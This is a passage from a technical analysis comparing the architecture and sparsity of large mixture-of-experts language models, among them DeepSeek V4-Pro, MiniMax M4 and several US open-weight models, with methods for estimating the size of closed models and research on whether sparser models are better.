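V4-Pro has the same hidden width and number of experts per layer as M4, but its experts are 60% as wide, and each token uses six of them instead of four. By our calculation, the routed experts hold 1.55 trillion parameters, of which a token uses 24 billion. From the published dimensions, we estimate that a token also uses about 19 billion parameters in attention, 4 billion in shared experts and 1 billion in the output table. The total is within rounding of DeepSeek's 49 billion, which gives us some confidence in using the same method on M4.

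V4-Pro's clearest advantage over V4-Flash is in factual recall. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 55.2 on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, and V4-Flash scored 30.1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 92.6 and 90.8. This fits the idea that models with more total parameters store more knowledge, but V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of total and active parameters. Total parameters also don't fully determine factual recall, since V4-Flash slightly outscored the larger, 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 on SimpleQA-Verified.

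### How V4-Pro routes a token

In most layers, the router calculates a raw score *z* for each of the 384 experts and converts it to an affinity score:

$$a = \sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{z})}$$

As in K3, the balancing biases affect only which experts the router picks. The weights of the six chosen experts come from their original affinity scores, scaled to add up to 1.

The function inside the square root is called softplus. DeepSeek-V3 used a sigmoid in its place, as MiniMax's M2 and M3 and Moonshot's K3 do. The functions behave differently when raw scores are high, as two chosen experts show:

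| Function | Weights for raw scores 1.9 and 1.1 | Weights for raw scores 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Square root of softplus | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.59 and 0.41 |

A sigmoid can't exceed 1, so it maps high scores to nearly the same value, and training has little effect on them. Softmax can give almost all the weight to one expert. The new function avoids both extremes, which is a plausible reason for the change, though DeepSeek doesn't explain it.

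The training software moves each expert's bias by a fixed 0.001 after every step. Even a bias of 0.1 takes only 100 of the run's roughly 350,000 steps to reach, although Moonshot designed Quantile Balancing because it considered such small adjustments slow.

The biases even out the load over a whole batch, which for V4-Pro contains up to 94.4 million tokens. Most of a single document's tokens can still go to a few experts, for example if the document is a long program in one language. DeepSeek therefore adds a balance loss, calculated separately for each training sequence. This loss has a weight of 0.0001, which is enough to discourage extreme cases without interfering much with prediction.

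### No limit on machines

Like Kimi K2, V4 drops the expert grouping of earlier DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V2 limited each token's experts to a small number of devices, as Li explains, and DeepSeek-V3 limited how many machines they could be spread across.

The limit could change many of the router's choices. Suppose eight machines each hold 48 of a layer's experts, and a token may use at most four machines. If the token's six best experts were spread at random, they would occupy five or six machines nearly half the time, and the router would have to replace at least one expert.

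To keep training efficient without the limit, DeepSeek redesigned how it divides the work among chips. It also wrote software that overlaps communication with computation by splitting the experts into small groups, called waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and up to 1.96 times where fast responses matter most.

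Whether the traffic can be hidden completely depends on the width of the experts. For hidden width *h* and inner width *d*, one expert does 6*hd* operations on a token. Sending the token out in 8-bit numbers and the result back in 16-bit numbers takes 3*h* bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d$$

operations per byte. For V4-Pro this is 6,144, so a connection of one gigabyte per second can keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations per second. M4's estimated inner width of 5,120 gives 10,240, which means M4 could hide its traffic on connections 40% slower.

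### Hash routing in the first three layers

The first three layers of V4-Pro choose experts using a fixed formula, called a hash function, instead of learning how to choose them. The formula assigns experts to each token based only on its ID number in the vocabulary, so the token "bank" goes to the same six experts in the first layer whether the text is about rivers or money. The second layer has its own 384 experts, also chosen only by ID.

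This probably loses little so early in the network, because attention has had only a layer or two to add context and the token's vector still mostly reflects which token it is. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and six experts assigned to each token, an average expert in these layers serves about 2,000 different tokens.

These layers can't collapse onto a few experts through the feedback loop that affects learned routers. The load may still be uneven unless the hash function accounts for how often each token appears, because a very common token always uses the same experts.

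DeepSeek-V3 had dense layers in this position, and M4 has four of them. Dense layers also avoid learned routing, but the costs differ:

| | V4-Pro's three hash layers | M4's four dense layers |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward parameters stored | 76 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Feed-forward parameters used per token, per layer | 0.46 billion | 0.55 billion |
| Copies of a token's vector sent to routed experts, per layer | up to 6 | none |

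The parameter counts are calculations, and those for M4 assume that each dense block is as wide as five experts. Computation per layer is similar, but V4-Pro stores far more parameters, which requires more memory and more traffic between chips. M4's dense blocks are simpler to run. Context can affect how they process a token, but all tokens share the same small set of parameters.

Hash routing chooses experts from the token alone, so a server could in principle prepare them before the layer starts. This could offset some of the drawbacks of hash routing.

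### Attention

V4-Pro alternates between two ways of shortening the record of earlier tokens (the KV cache). Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer picks up to 1,024 entries to read. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, about 7,800 for a million-token text. Both also read the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs.

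M4 instead reads 2,048 uncompressed tokens in every layer. V4-Pro can cover more of the text, but only in summarized form.

The two models also differ in how many parameters attention uses. Both have 128 heads, and V4-Pro's heads have 512 numbers each. With plain matrices, V4-Pro would need about 940 million parameters per layer to produce the queries and combine the heads' results. DeepSeek instead compresses the token's vector to 1,536 numbers before producing the queries, and combines the results in 16 groups before merging the groups. These two changes cut the figure to about 300 million, which saves almost 40 billion active parameters over the whole model. M4 appears to use plain matrices and heads half as long, with around 430 million parameters per layer. The difference in attention accounts for most of the gap between V4-Pro's 25 billion always-active parameters and M4's 38 billion.

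### Loss spikes in training

DeepSeek had serious trouble keeping V4's training stable. The loss sometimes spiked, and going back to an earlier saved version of the model helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently came with outliers, or extremely large values, in the MoE layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse. DeepSeek found two remedies.

The first, Anticipatory Routing, separates changes in the router from changes in the rest of the model. Some steps before the model trains on a batch, the software runs the batch through the model and stores the router's choices. When training reaches that batch, the updated model processes it but sends each token to the experts chosen earlier. A sudden change in the model's parameters therefore can't immediately change where tokens go and, through that, change the parameters further.

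The extra pass makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek uses it only after a spike. The system then goes back a short distance, trains with Anticipatory Routing for a while, and returns to normal training. DeepSeek says the overall slowdown is negligible and the model's quality doesn't suffer.

The second remedy limits the two lists of numbers that a gated expert multiplies together. If two matching entries are both 100, their product is 10,000. DeepSeek keeps the entries of one list between −10 and 10, and caps the input to the other list's non-linear function at 10. Every product then stays between about −100 and 100, the same range Moonshot chose for K3.

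V4 also passes four vectors per token between layers, where most transformers pass one, and mixes them along the way. DeepSeek found that unrestricted mixing often made training unstable in deep networks, so it requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1. This prevents mixing from amplifying the vectors.

DeepSeek acknowledges it doesn't fully understand why Anticipatory Routing and the limits on values work. It also didn't test whether greater sparsity causes more spikes. V4-Flash needed the same limits even though its expert sparsity was only 43, so sparsity may not be the main cause. The reports show that balancing the load isn't enough to make a large MoE model stable, and MiniMax will have had to deal with the same risk of instability in M4.

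### Four-bit experts

V4-Pro stores its routed experts in a 4-bit format. Each weight can take only 16 values, and every group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. Rounding a finished model this way can damage it, so DeepSeek rounded the experts' weights during post-training to let the model adapt to the lower precision.

The training software keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight. Before each pass, it rounds the weight to 4 bits and converts the result to 8 bits for the arithmetic. It then applies the update to the 32-bit copy. DeepSeek found that the conversion from 4 to 8 bits loses no information, so it could use its existing 8-bit training system unchanged.

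V4-Pro's routed experts take up about 0.82 TB at 4 bits, including the scaling factors, compared with about 1.55 TB at 8 bits. The saving of roughly 725 GB equals the memory of five Ascend 950DTs, or about $160,000 of HBM at MiniMax's estimated price. The other parameters take up so little space that compressing them further would hardly matter.

The format also nearly halves the data a chip reads for each expert, which speeds up decoding. It doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, because they multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could be a third more efficient at this 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication.

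### What changed in V4.1

The general release of V4-Pro on 13 August 2026, four months after the preview, brought better performance on agent tasks, new settings for reasoning effort and new prices. The announcement, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro GA Release* by DeepSeek (2026), mentions no change to the architecture.

A month later, DeepSeek began to phase out V4-Pro. In its launch post for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would send all API requests for V4-Pro to the new model until V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek's next release, on 17 October, was an update to V4.1-Flash. Anyone can still run V4-Pro from its published weights.

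V4.1-Flash, the model that DeepInfer-Mac runs on a laptop, keeps V4-Pro's expert counts and therefore its expert sparsity of 64. Its experts are narrower, with an inner width of 2,304, and its 40 layers hold 552 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it differs from V4-Pro in several other ways:

- **Opening layers:** DeepSeek appears to have dropped hash routing, since it describes every feed-forward layer as a standard MoE layer.
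- **Balancing:** each expert has separate biases for text and image tokens. If a batch had seven text tokens for every image token, an expert with twice its fair share of images and six-sevenths of its share of text would look perfectly balanced overall. Separate biases correct both.
- **Active parameters:** most tokens in a prompt pass through only the first 20 layers and use 8 billion parameters. Tokens the model writes use all 40 layers and 16 billion.
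- **Attention:** groups of layers share one record of earlier tokens, stored mostly in 4 bits.

V4.1-Flash still uses hashing in a separate memory called Engram, which holds 196 billion parameters. The model looks these up using hashes of the last two, three or four tokens. Like hash-routed experts, the lookups add stored knowledge with little computation, but unlike those experts, they can return different parameters for "river bank" and "savings bank".

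DeepSeek kept the limits on values inside the experts when training V4.1-Flash, and reports no instability over the whole run. V4.1-Flash has the same expert sparsity as V4-Pro, so a sparsity of 64 evidently doesn't have to make training unstable. But V4.1-Flash is much smaller and differs in many other ways, so it's unclear from this result what solved the problem.

DeepSeek also says that, before post-training, V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. That count excludes Engram, which brings the model to nearly half V4-Pro's size. DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better training data.

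## US models: what is public and what is estimated

MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all publish total and active parameter counts for their best models. The leading US developers generally don't, so a like-for-like comparison with M4 is mostly impossible. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether M4 is sparser than Claude Fable 5.2, which beats M4 on demanding programming tests. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) notes that developers often withhold the sizes of the most widely used models. Outsiders can't count the parameters either, because US labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers (Scientific American, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

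US developers used to disclose more about the size of their models. In 2021, Google published the full dimensions of its Switch Transformer models. OpenAI left the size of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Google has since described Gemini models as sparse mixtures of experts without giving their parameter counts.

### US models with public sizes

Several US companies do publish sizes for models whose weights they release, or plan to release:

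| Model | Developer | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 109 | 17 | 15.6% | April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 | 17 | 4.3% | April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | about 2,000 | 288 | about 14% | Previewed only |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% | August 2025 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 400 | 13 | 3.3% | January 2026 |
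| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 | 55 | 10% | 2026 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 | 41 | 4.2% | July 2026 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 276 | 12 | 4.3% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 | 42 | 5.1% | October 2026 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 | 17 | 2.9% | Planned for November 2026 |

The active shares are calculations. Four of these models have expert layouts that are useful to set beside M4's:

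| | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Trinity Large | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE layers | 36 | 24 | 54 | 64 |
| Routed experts per MoE layer | 128 | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Routed experts per token (top-*k*) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shared experts per MoE layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert sparsity | 32 | 128 | 64 | 43 |

**Inkling** comes closest to a trillion parameters. Its developer, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, released it on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Raschka reports that Inkling's first two layers are dense, which leaves 64 MoE layers, the same number as in M4.

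The size of Inkling's experts can be calculated by the same subtraction used for M4. Inkling has 934 billion idle parameters in 64 × 250 idle experts, or about 58 million parameters per expert. M4 has 1.5 times as many routed experts per layer, and each is nearly twice as large, so its routed experts hold 2.8 times as many parameters. Yet M4 uses only about a quarter more routed-expert parameters per token than Inkling (28 billion against 22 billion).

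The company's next model is closer to M4 in sparsity. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives 594 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones. The total is more than double that of the first Inkling-Small, and the active count is about 40% higher. The company launched the model on 5 November with closed weights and said it would publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete.

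**Trinity Large**, from the start-up Arcee AI, has the routing most like M4's. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists four routed experts per token and one shared expert, as in M4. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives its total and active parameter counts, which work out to about 28 million parameters per expert, a quarter as many as in each of M4's.

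M4 has 23 times as many parameters as **gpt-oss-120b**, OpenAI's largest model in the table. gpt-oss-120b has the same number of routed experts per layer as MiniMax's M3 and uses the same number per token. Li describes gpt-oss-120b as an ultra-sparse design meant for local use.

Meta's **Llama 4** models differ widely in sparsity. Maverick sends each token to just one of 128 routed experts, so its expert sparsity is higher than M4's. It still uses 4.3% of its parameters per token, because only every other layer has experts. By calculation, the routed experts supply about 3 billion of its 17 billion active parameters, and the other 14 billion are active for every token.

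Behemoth is the only model in the table of roughly M4's size, but its design was less sparse, with 16 experts per MoE layer and 288 billion active parameters, more than four times M4's 66 billion. Meta previewed it in April 2025, while it was still training, but hadn't released it when the company moved on from Llama a year later. Behemoth therefore shows that a US company planned a model of this size, but it provides little evidence of how such a model performs.

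The full name of **Nemotron 3 Ultra** includes its sizes. *Inkling-NVFP4*, a page from the model-hosting company Doubleword, lists it as "550B A55B", meaning 550 billion parameters in total and 55 billion active. It has a fifth of M4's total parameters and uses 11 billion fewer per token. Its design also uses Nvidia's LatentMoE, the technique that Moonshot adopted for Kimi K3.

**Muse Spark Open** is the open-weight version of Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026 as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls the original a clean break from Llama. Meta had not published its parameter count or routing design by 10 July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, which treated the claim that it was a mixture of experts as speculation. In October, Meta released the weights of version 1.2,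 with extra safety training, and gave the sizes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence restricts commercial use more than Apache 2.0 does.

Meta says two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each can hold the whole model. M4 would need six of them at 8 bits per parameter, or three at 4 bits.

### Remarks and leaks

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can check its stated size by counting the parameters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. The model has 314 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, and each token uses two of those experts.

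The best-known figures for later Grok models come from Musk's remarks. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. If he was right, xAI had a model larger than M4 well over a year before M4 came out. These figures are less trustworthy than those in a model card, because an executive may round numbers or describe a plan that later changes. Without active parameter counts, the totals also don't show how sparse the models are.

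Leaks and rumours are even weaker evidence. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 110 billion active. It says these are widely cited estimates inferred from the model's speed and behaviour, and that OpenAI hasn't confirmed them.

There are two reasons to doubt the blog's GPT-5.5 figures. First, they look a lot like the leaked GPT-4 details that SemiAnalysis published in 2023, which put that model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each. The blog apparently reused the size of one expert as the active parameter count. Second, the blog gets a published design wrong. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 256 routed experts and top-8 routing, but DeepSeek's report gives 384 and top-6.

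### Estimating size from price

Running a bigger model costs more, so outsiders often try to estimate a model's size from the price of its output. The simplest method assumes that the price per token is proportional to the number of active parameters. The estimator divides the price of a model of known size by its number of active parameters, then applies the same rate to the model of unknown size.

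Muse Spark 1.3 is a good test of size estimates because its active parameter count can now be inferred from a published source. The catalogue entry *Muse Spark 1.3* lists its size as undisclosed and its output price as $4.25 per million tokens. But PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's team, says the model shares its base with Muse Spark Open, so it should have 42 billion active parameters.

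Each of the four reference models leads to a different estimate. The prices for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, come from *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a study of how models reason that reports the cost of its API calls.

| Reference model | Output price per million tokens | Active parameters (billions) | Price per billion active parameters | Estimate for Muse Spark 1.3 (billions) |
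|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, at launch | $15.00 | 104.2 | $0.144 | 30 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $2.50 | 32.6 | $0.077 | 55 |
| MiniMax M4 | $3.10 | 66 | $0.047 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.18 | 5.1 | $0.035 | 120 |

The four estimates range from 30 to 120 billion. The correct value is in that range, but someone who didn't know it would have no good reason to prefer the low end. The geometric mean of the estimates is 65 billion, about 55% too high.

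Estimating the total is even harder because it also requires guessing what share of the parameters is active. That share ranges from 2.4% to 10% in M4 and the recent US models above. Combined with the range for active parameters, this gives Muse Spark 1.3 a total between 0.3 and 5 trillion. The actual figure is 0.816 trillion. The estimated range also includes most of the large models discussed so far, including M4.

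The method is no more precise for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose size is still secret. *Reasoning Shift* lists the model at $3.00 per million output tokens. At the same four rates, that price implies between 21 and 85 billion active parameters.

Part of the spread arises because many companies host gpt-oss-120b and compete for customers, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model has no competitor selling the same model and can charge more, so estimates based on gpt-oss-120b's price make closed models look too large. Estimates based on M4's price have the same problem, either because M4 is cheap to run or because MiniMax accepts a thin margin. M4 has 57% more active parameters than Muse Spark 1.3 and costs 27% less per output token.

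*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, finds the same problem in a wider sample. Prices don't rise steadily with total parameters, and models with similar active parameter counts can have quite different prices. Hosts also tend to set prices close to the developer's, so comparing more hosts may only repeat one company's pricing decision.

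### Estimating size from speed

Output speed seems more promising, because it depends on physical limits. When a model serves one user, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory for each token. Dividing memory bandwidth by output speed therefore gives the most data the model can be reading per token:

$$\text{active parameters} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

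Muse Spark Open allows a test of this too. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) passes on a figure from Apple, that four Macs together generate just over 36 tokens per second. Meta gives the memory bandwidth of one M5 Ultra machine as 1.2 TB/s. If Apple used four of those, the formula gives these upper limits, in billions of active parameters:

| Precision | Machines work one after another | All four work at once |
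|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17 | 67 |
| 8 bits | 33 | 133 |
| 4 bits | 67 | 267 |

The limit depends on how the software divides the model. If each machine holds a quarter of the layers, a token passes through the machines in turn and only one reads at a time. If each machine holds a slice of every layer, all four read at once. Without knowing the division or the precision, an outsider gets a limit anywhere from 17 to 267 billion. The true figure is 42 billion, so the machines can't be working in turn with 16-bit or 8-bit weights unless the software produces several tokens per pass.

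This example is easy because the hardware is known and there is probably only one user. A commercial service runs large batches that use nearly all the experts, so the time per pass depends mainly on the total number of parameters and the number of chips they are split across.

If a service runs on Nvidia's GB300 and gives each user 146 tokens per second, the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for M4, each pass takes 6.8 milliseconds at one token per pass. A chip can read at most 55 GB in that time. At 8 bits per parameter, fifteen chips could read all of Muse Spark Open in one pass, and fifty could read all of M4, so a customer could not tell the two services apart by measuring their speed.

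### Estimating size from memorized text

Nikolić estimates a model's size from the text it has memorized. Larger models can generally reproduce more of the popular texts in their training data, so he builds a profile of how accurately each model does this for many texts and fragment lengths. He compares two profiles with a statistical test to judge which model is larger. He also reduces each profile to a single number and converts it to a parameter count, using open-weight models with public sizes.

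On the open-weight models, both methods gave reliable lower bounds. When Nikolić applied them to closed models, they ranked each company's models in the expected order. The results also suggested that some developers have made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others have kept them below a fixed size.

This is probably the best of the three approaches for comparing closed models with M4, since it needs no guesses about hardware or profit margins. But it can't show that a closed model is smaller than M4, because the true size may be well above the lower bound. A model will look smaller than it is if its developer removes repeated texts from the training data or trains the model not to recite them. The method also provides little information about the number of active parameters, and therefore about sparsity.

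Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide to a model's size than any of these methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), published two weeks after Inkling's release, describes a model that performs about as well as Inkling with 28% of its parameters.

### How far the comparison with M4 goes

M4 activates a smaller share of its parameters than any of the ten US models with public sizes listed above. The margin over Inkling 2 Small, which activates 2.9%, is narrow. At that share, M4 would have about 78 billion active parameters instead of 66 billion.

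M4's expert sparsity of 96 is higher than that of gpt-oss-120b, Trinity Large and Inkling, but lower than Maverick's 128. Google's largest Switch Transformer had an expert sparsity of 2,048. Whether M4 is sparser than a given US model can therefore depend on the measure used.

None of this supports a claim about US models in general. The models with public sizes are unrepresentative, because companies often design open-weight models to fit on other people's hardware, such as two desktop computers or a single server. Such limits tend to raise the share of parameters that are active, as one did for MiniMax's Text-01. AiSeek reports that Meta ranks Muse Spark Open as less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps closed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta run their best models in their own or rented data centres, where they can spread the experts over many chips, so those models could easily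 be as sparse as M4 or sparser.

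## How sparse M4 is beside other models, and whether sparser is better

M4 uses a smaller share of its parameters per token than any other model in the table below, although Llama 4 Maverick has higher expert sparsity. The table lists the models already discussed whose expert layouts are known, plus three more from China, in order of active share.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share | Routed experts per MoE layer | Top-*k* | Expert sparsity |
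|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 2,740 | 66 | 2.4% | 384 | 4 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% | 384 | 6 | 64 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 384 | 8 | 48 |
| Trinity Large | 400 | 13 | 3.3% | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,780 | 104.2 | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | 56 |
| Inkling | 975 | 41 | 4.2% | 256 | 6 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 4.3% | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| MiniMax M2 | 229.9 | 9.8 | 4.3% | 256 | 8 | 32 |
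| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 4.3% | 512 | 10 | 51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| Ling-1T | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 | 23 | 5.4% | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 5.4% | 256 | 8 | 32 |

The three additions are Ant Group's Ling-1T (October 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Z.ai's GLM-5 (both February 2026). Ling-1T and GLM-5 keep DeepSeek-V3's 256 routed experts and top-8 routing, which gives them a third of M4's expert sparsity. Alibaba went further with Qwen3.5, which has 512 small experts per layer but well under a trillion parameters. Alibaba says its larger Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters but doesn't say how many are active.

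Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 may be closer to M4 than any of these. Baidu says it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which fewer than 3%, or 72 billion, are active. These figures aren't enough to work out its expert sparsity. All of these models are at least nine months older than M4, so they are a poor guide to what the same companies are building now.

The models' ranking depends a lot on how sparsity is measured. Maverick is seventh by active share but first by expert sparsity. Five models have an expert sparsity of exactly 32, yet their active shares range from 4.3% to 5.4%.

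M4 would also be sparser than Maverick if shared experts were counted. A token in M4 uses five of the 385 experts in a layer, or one in 77, while a token in Maverick uses two of 129, or about one in 65. M4 is therefore the sparsest or second-sparsest model in the table, depending on how one counts.

### More experts for the same training compute

The best evidence on whether its sparsity makes M4 better comes from experiments that change sparsity while holding other things fixed. For *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained MoE models of many sizes and sparsity levels on fixed compute budgets.

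The number of operations in training is roughly six times the active parameters times the training tokens. With 10<sup>20</sup> operations, one of the budgets in the study, a model with 1 billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and a model with 500 million can train on about 33 billion. Idle experts do not add to this count. A designer can therefore give a model more total parameters, fewer active parameters and more training tokens with the same compute.

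The results matched that reasoning. When the researchers let the total size vary freely, the loss fell as sparsity rose, at every budget they tried. The best total size increased with sparsity, while the best active size decreased. The benefit of sparsity did not shrink noticeably at larger budgets.

When total parameters are limited, sparser is not always better, because extra sparsity can then only remove active parameters, and beyond some point the model does too little computation per token. The best level of sparsity for each total size was higher for larger models, since a large model with many active parameters uses up the compute budget before it has seen enough tokens.

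The paper contradicts itself on how the best sparsity changes when training compute grows and total size stays fixed. The main text says it falls, and the summary of findings says it rises. The main text is more plausible, because a developer with more compute can use more active parameters and still train on enough tokens. Later researchers also read the result this way. Memory limits M4's total size, and its training compute was far larger than any in the study. Both conditions favour a less sparse model than the unrestricted experiments do.

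Tian and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) measured the benefit differently in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They defined "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to perform equally well. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that leverage rose as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget grew. To test this, they trained an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally, and the MoE model used less than a seventh of the compute.

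That large saving comes from having experts at all, and it doesn't show how much a developer gains by raising expert sparsity from 32 to 96. Ant Group built the small model as a pilot for the series that includes Ling-1T, and still stopped at 32.

### Knowledge gains more than reasoning

These studies mostly measure loss, and a lower loss doesn't improve every ability equally. Abnar and colleagues compared models that had the same loss but different levels of sparsity. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, where a model has to answer questions about a passage.

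The researchers suspect that sparser models do worse here because they do less computation per token. They also tested models that reasoned in steps before answering, which adds computation by adding tokens. MoE models gained more from this than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Two other groups found a similar split between memorization and reasoning. Abnar and colleagues report that Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found that adding experts kept improving memorization, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total size. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) varied total parameters, active parameters and top-*k* separately at fixed compute. Adding total parameters kept improving results on tests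 of memorized knowledge, but on mathematical reasoning the gains stopped and sometimes reversed, even as training loss continued to fall. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering changed this pattern.

For M4, this suggests that having 384 experts per layer helps its knowledge more than its reasoning. Too little computation is less of a concern than its 2.4% active share would suggest, because its 66 billion active parameters are more than any other model in the table has except Kimi K3. MiniMax almost tripled the active count from M3 while making the model sparser, so M4 has more total parameters and more active ones, which these experiments trade against each other. M4 also writes unusually long answers, which adds computation in the way that helped the small MoE models.

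### Repeated data

Developers often run out of new text and repeat some of it in training, which the experiments so far don't account for. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* shows that repetition hurts sparse models sooner than denser ones.

The researchers, from Stanford and the University of Washington, trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. Each model trained on 20 tokens per active parameter, but the number of unique tokens varied. A model with 80 million active parameters, for example, always trained on 1.6 billion tokens. In one run these were all different, and in another they were the same 50 million repeated 32 times.

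| Times the data repeats | Dense models | MoE models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Little or no harm | Noticeable harm |
| 8 | Slight harm | Growing harm, but still ahead of dense |
| 16 | Moderate harm | Still ahead of dense |
| 32 | Ahead of MoE | Behind dense |

The harm from repeating training text depended on total parameters. Repetition harmed a dense model with 200 million parameters about as much as MoE models with 158 and 244 million in total, although those had only 80 million active each. Parameters that are inactive for one token are used for others, so they still contribute to memorizing the text.

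Routing seems to contribute. A tenth of the way through training, about 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one saved version of the model to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore soon settles on a fixed portion of the data, and when the data repeats, it trains on that small portion repeatedly. Repetition also makes the experts harder to replace. Going from no repetition to 32 repetitions raised the damage from switching off one expert by a factor of 1.1 in a model with 16 experts, and by 2.3 in one with 128.

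Dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero during training, partly remedies the overfitting. With strong dropout, or similar methods that switch off whole expert outputs, MoE models stayed ahead of dense ones even after 64 repetitions. But strong dropout makes a model worse when little of the data repeats, and none of the methods fully matched training on new text. Dropout did not make the routing less fixed, so the overfitting probably comes mainly from what the experts learn and less from which tokens they get.

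How much of this applies to M4 depends on its training data. MiniMax said in its M3 launch post that it can now scale its data to around 100 trillion tokens, after rebuilding its pipeline for documents that mix text and images. With that much data, it would have had little reason to repeat the whole set four times. It may still have repeated small, valuable sources. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it went over Wikipedia 3.4 times but didn't get through all of its web data even once. If MiniMax repeated some sources heavily, M4's size would make it more likely to memorize them.

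The damage can be limited to those sources. When the researchers mixed repeated code with fresh web text, the model got worse at code, but got worse at web text only when code made up at least half of the mix. Fresh web text also reduced the effect of repeating academic papers, perhaps because the two kinds of text are similar.

### What changes on a real cluster

An idle expert adds no arithmetic, but on a cluster of chips it takes up memory, adds traffic and leaves each expert with fewer tokens at a time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), who work at Amazon, account for these effects in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They measure a developer's budget in chips and days instead of operations.

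Their method combines a formula and a simulator. The formula, fitted to about 150 training runs, predicts the loss from a design's total size, sparsity, expert width and training tokens. The simulator, built from timings on Nvidia B200 chips, predicts how fast a cluster can train that design. The program then tries thousands of combinations and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss at the end of the available training time.

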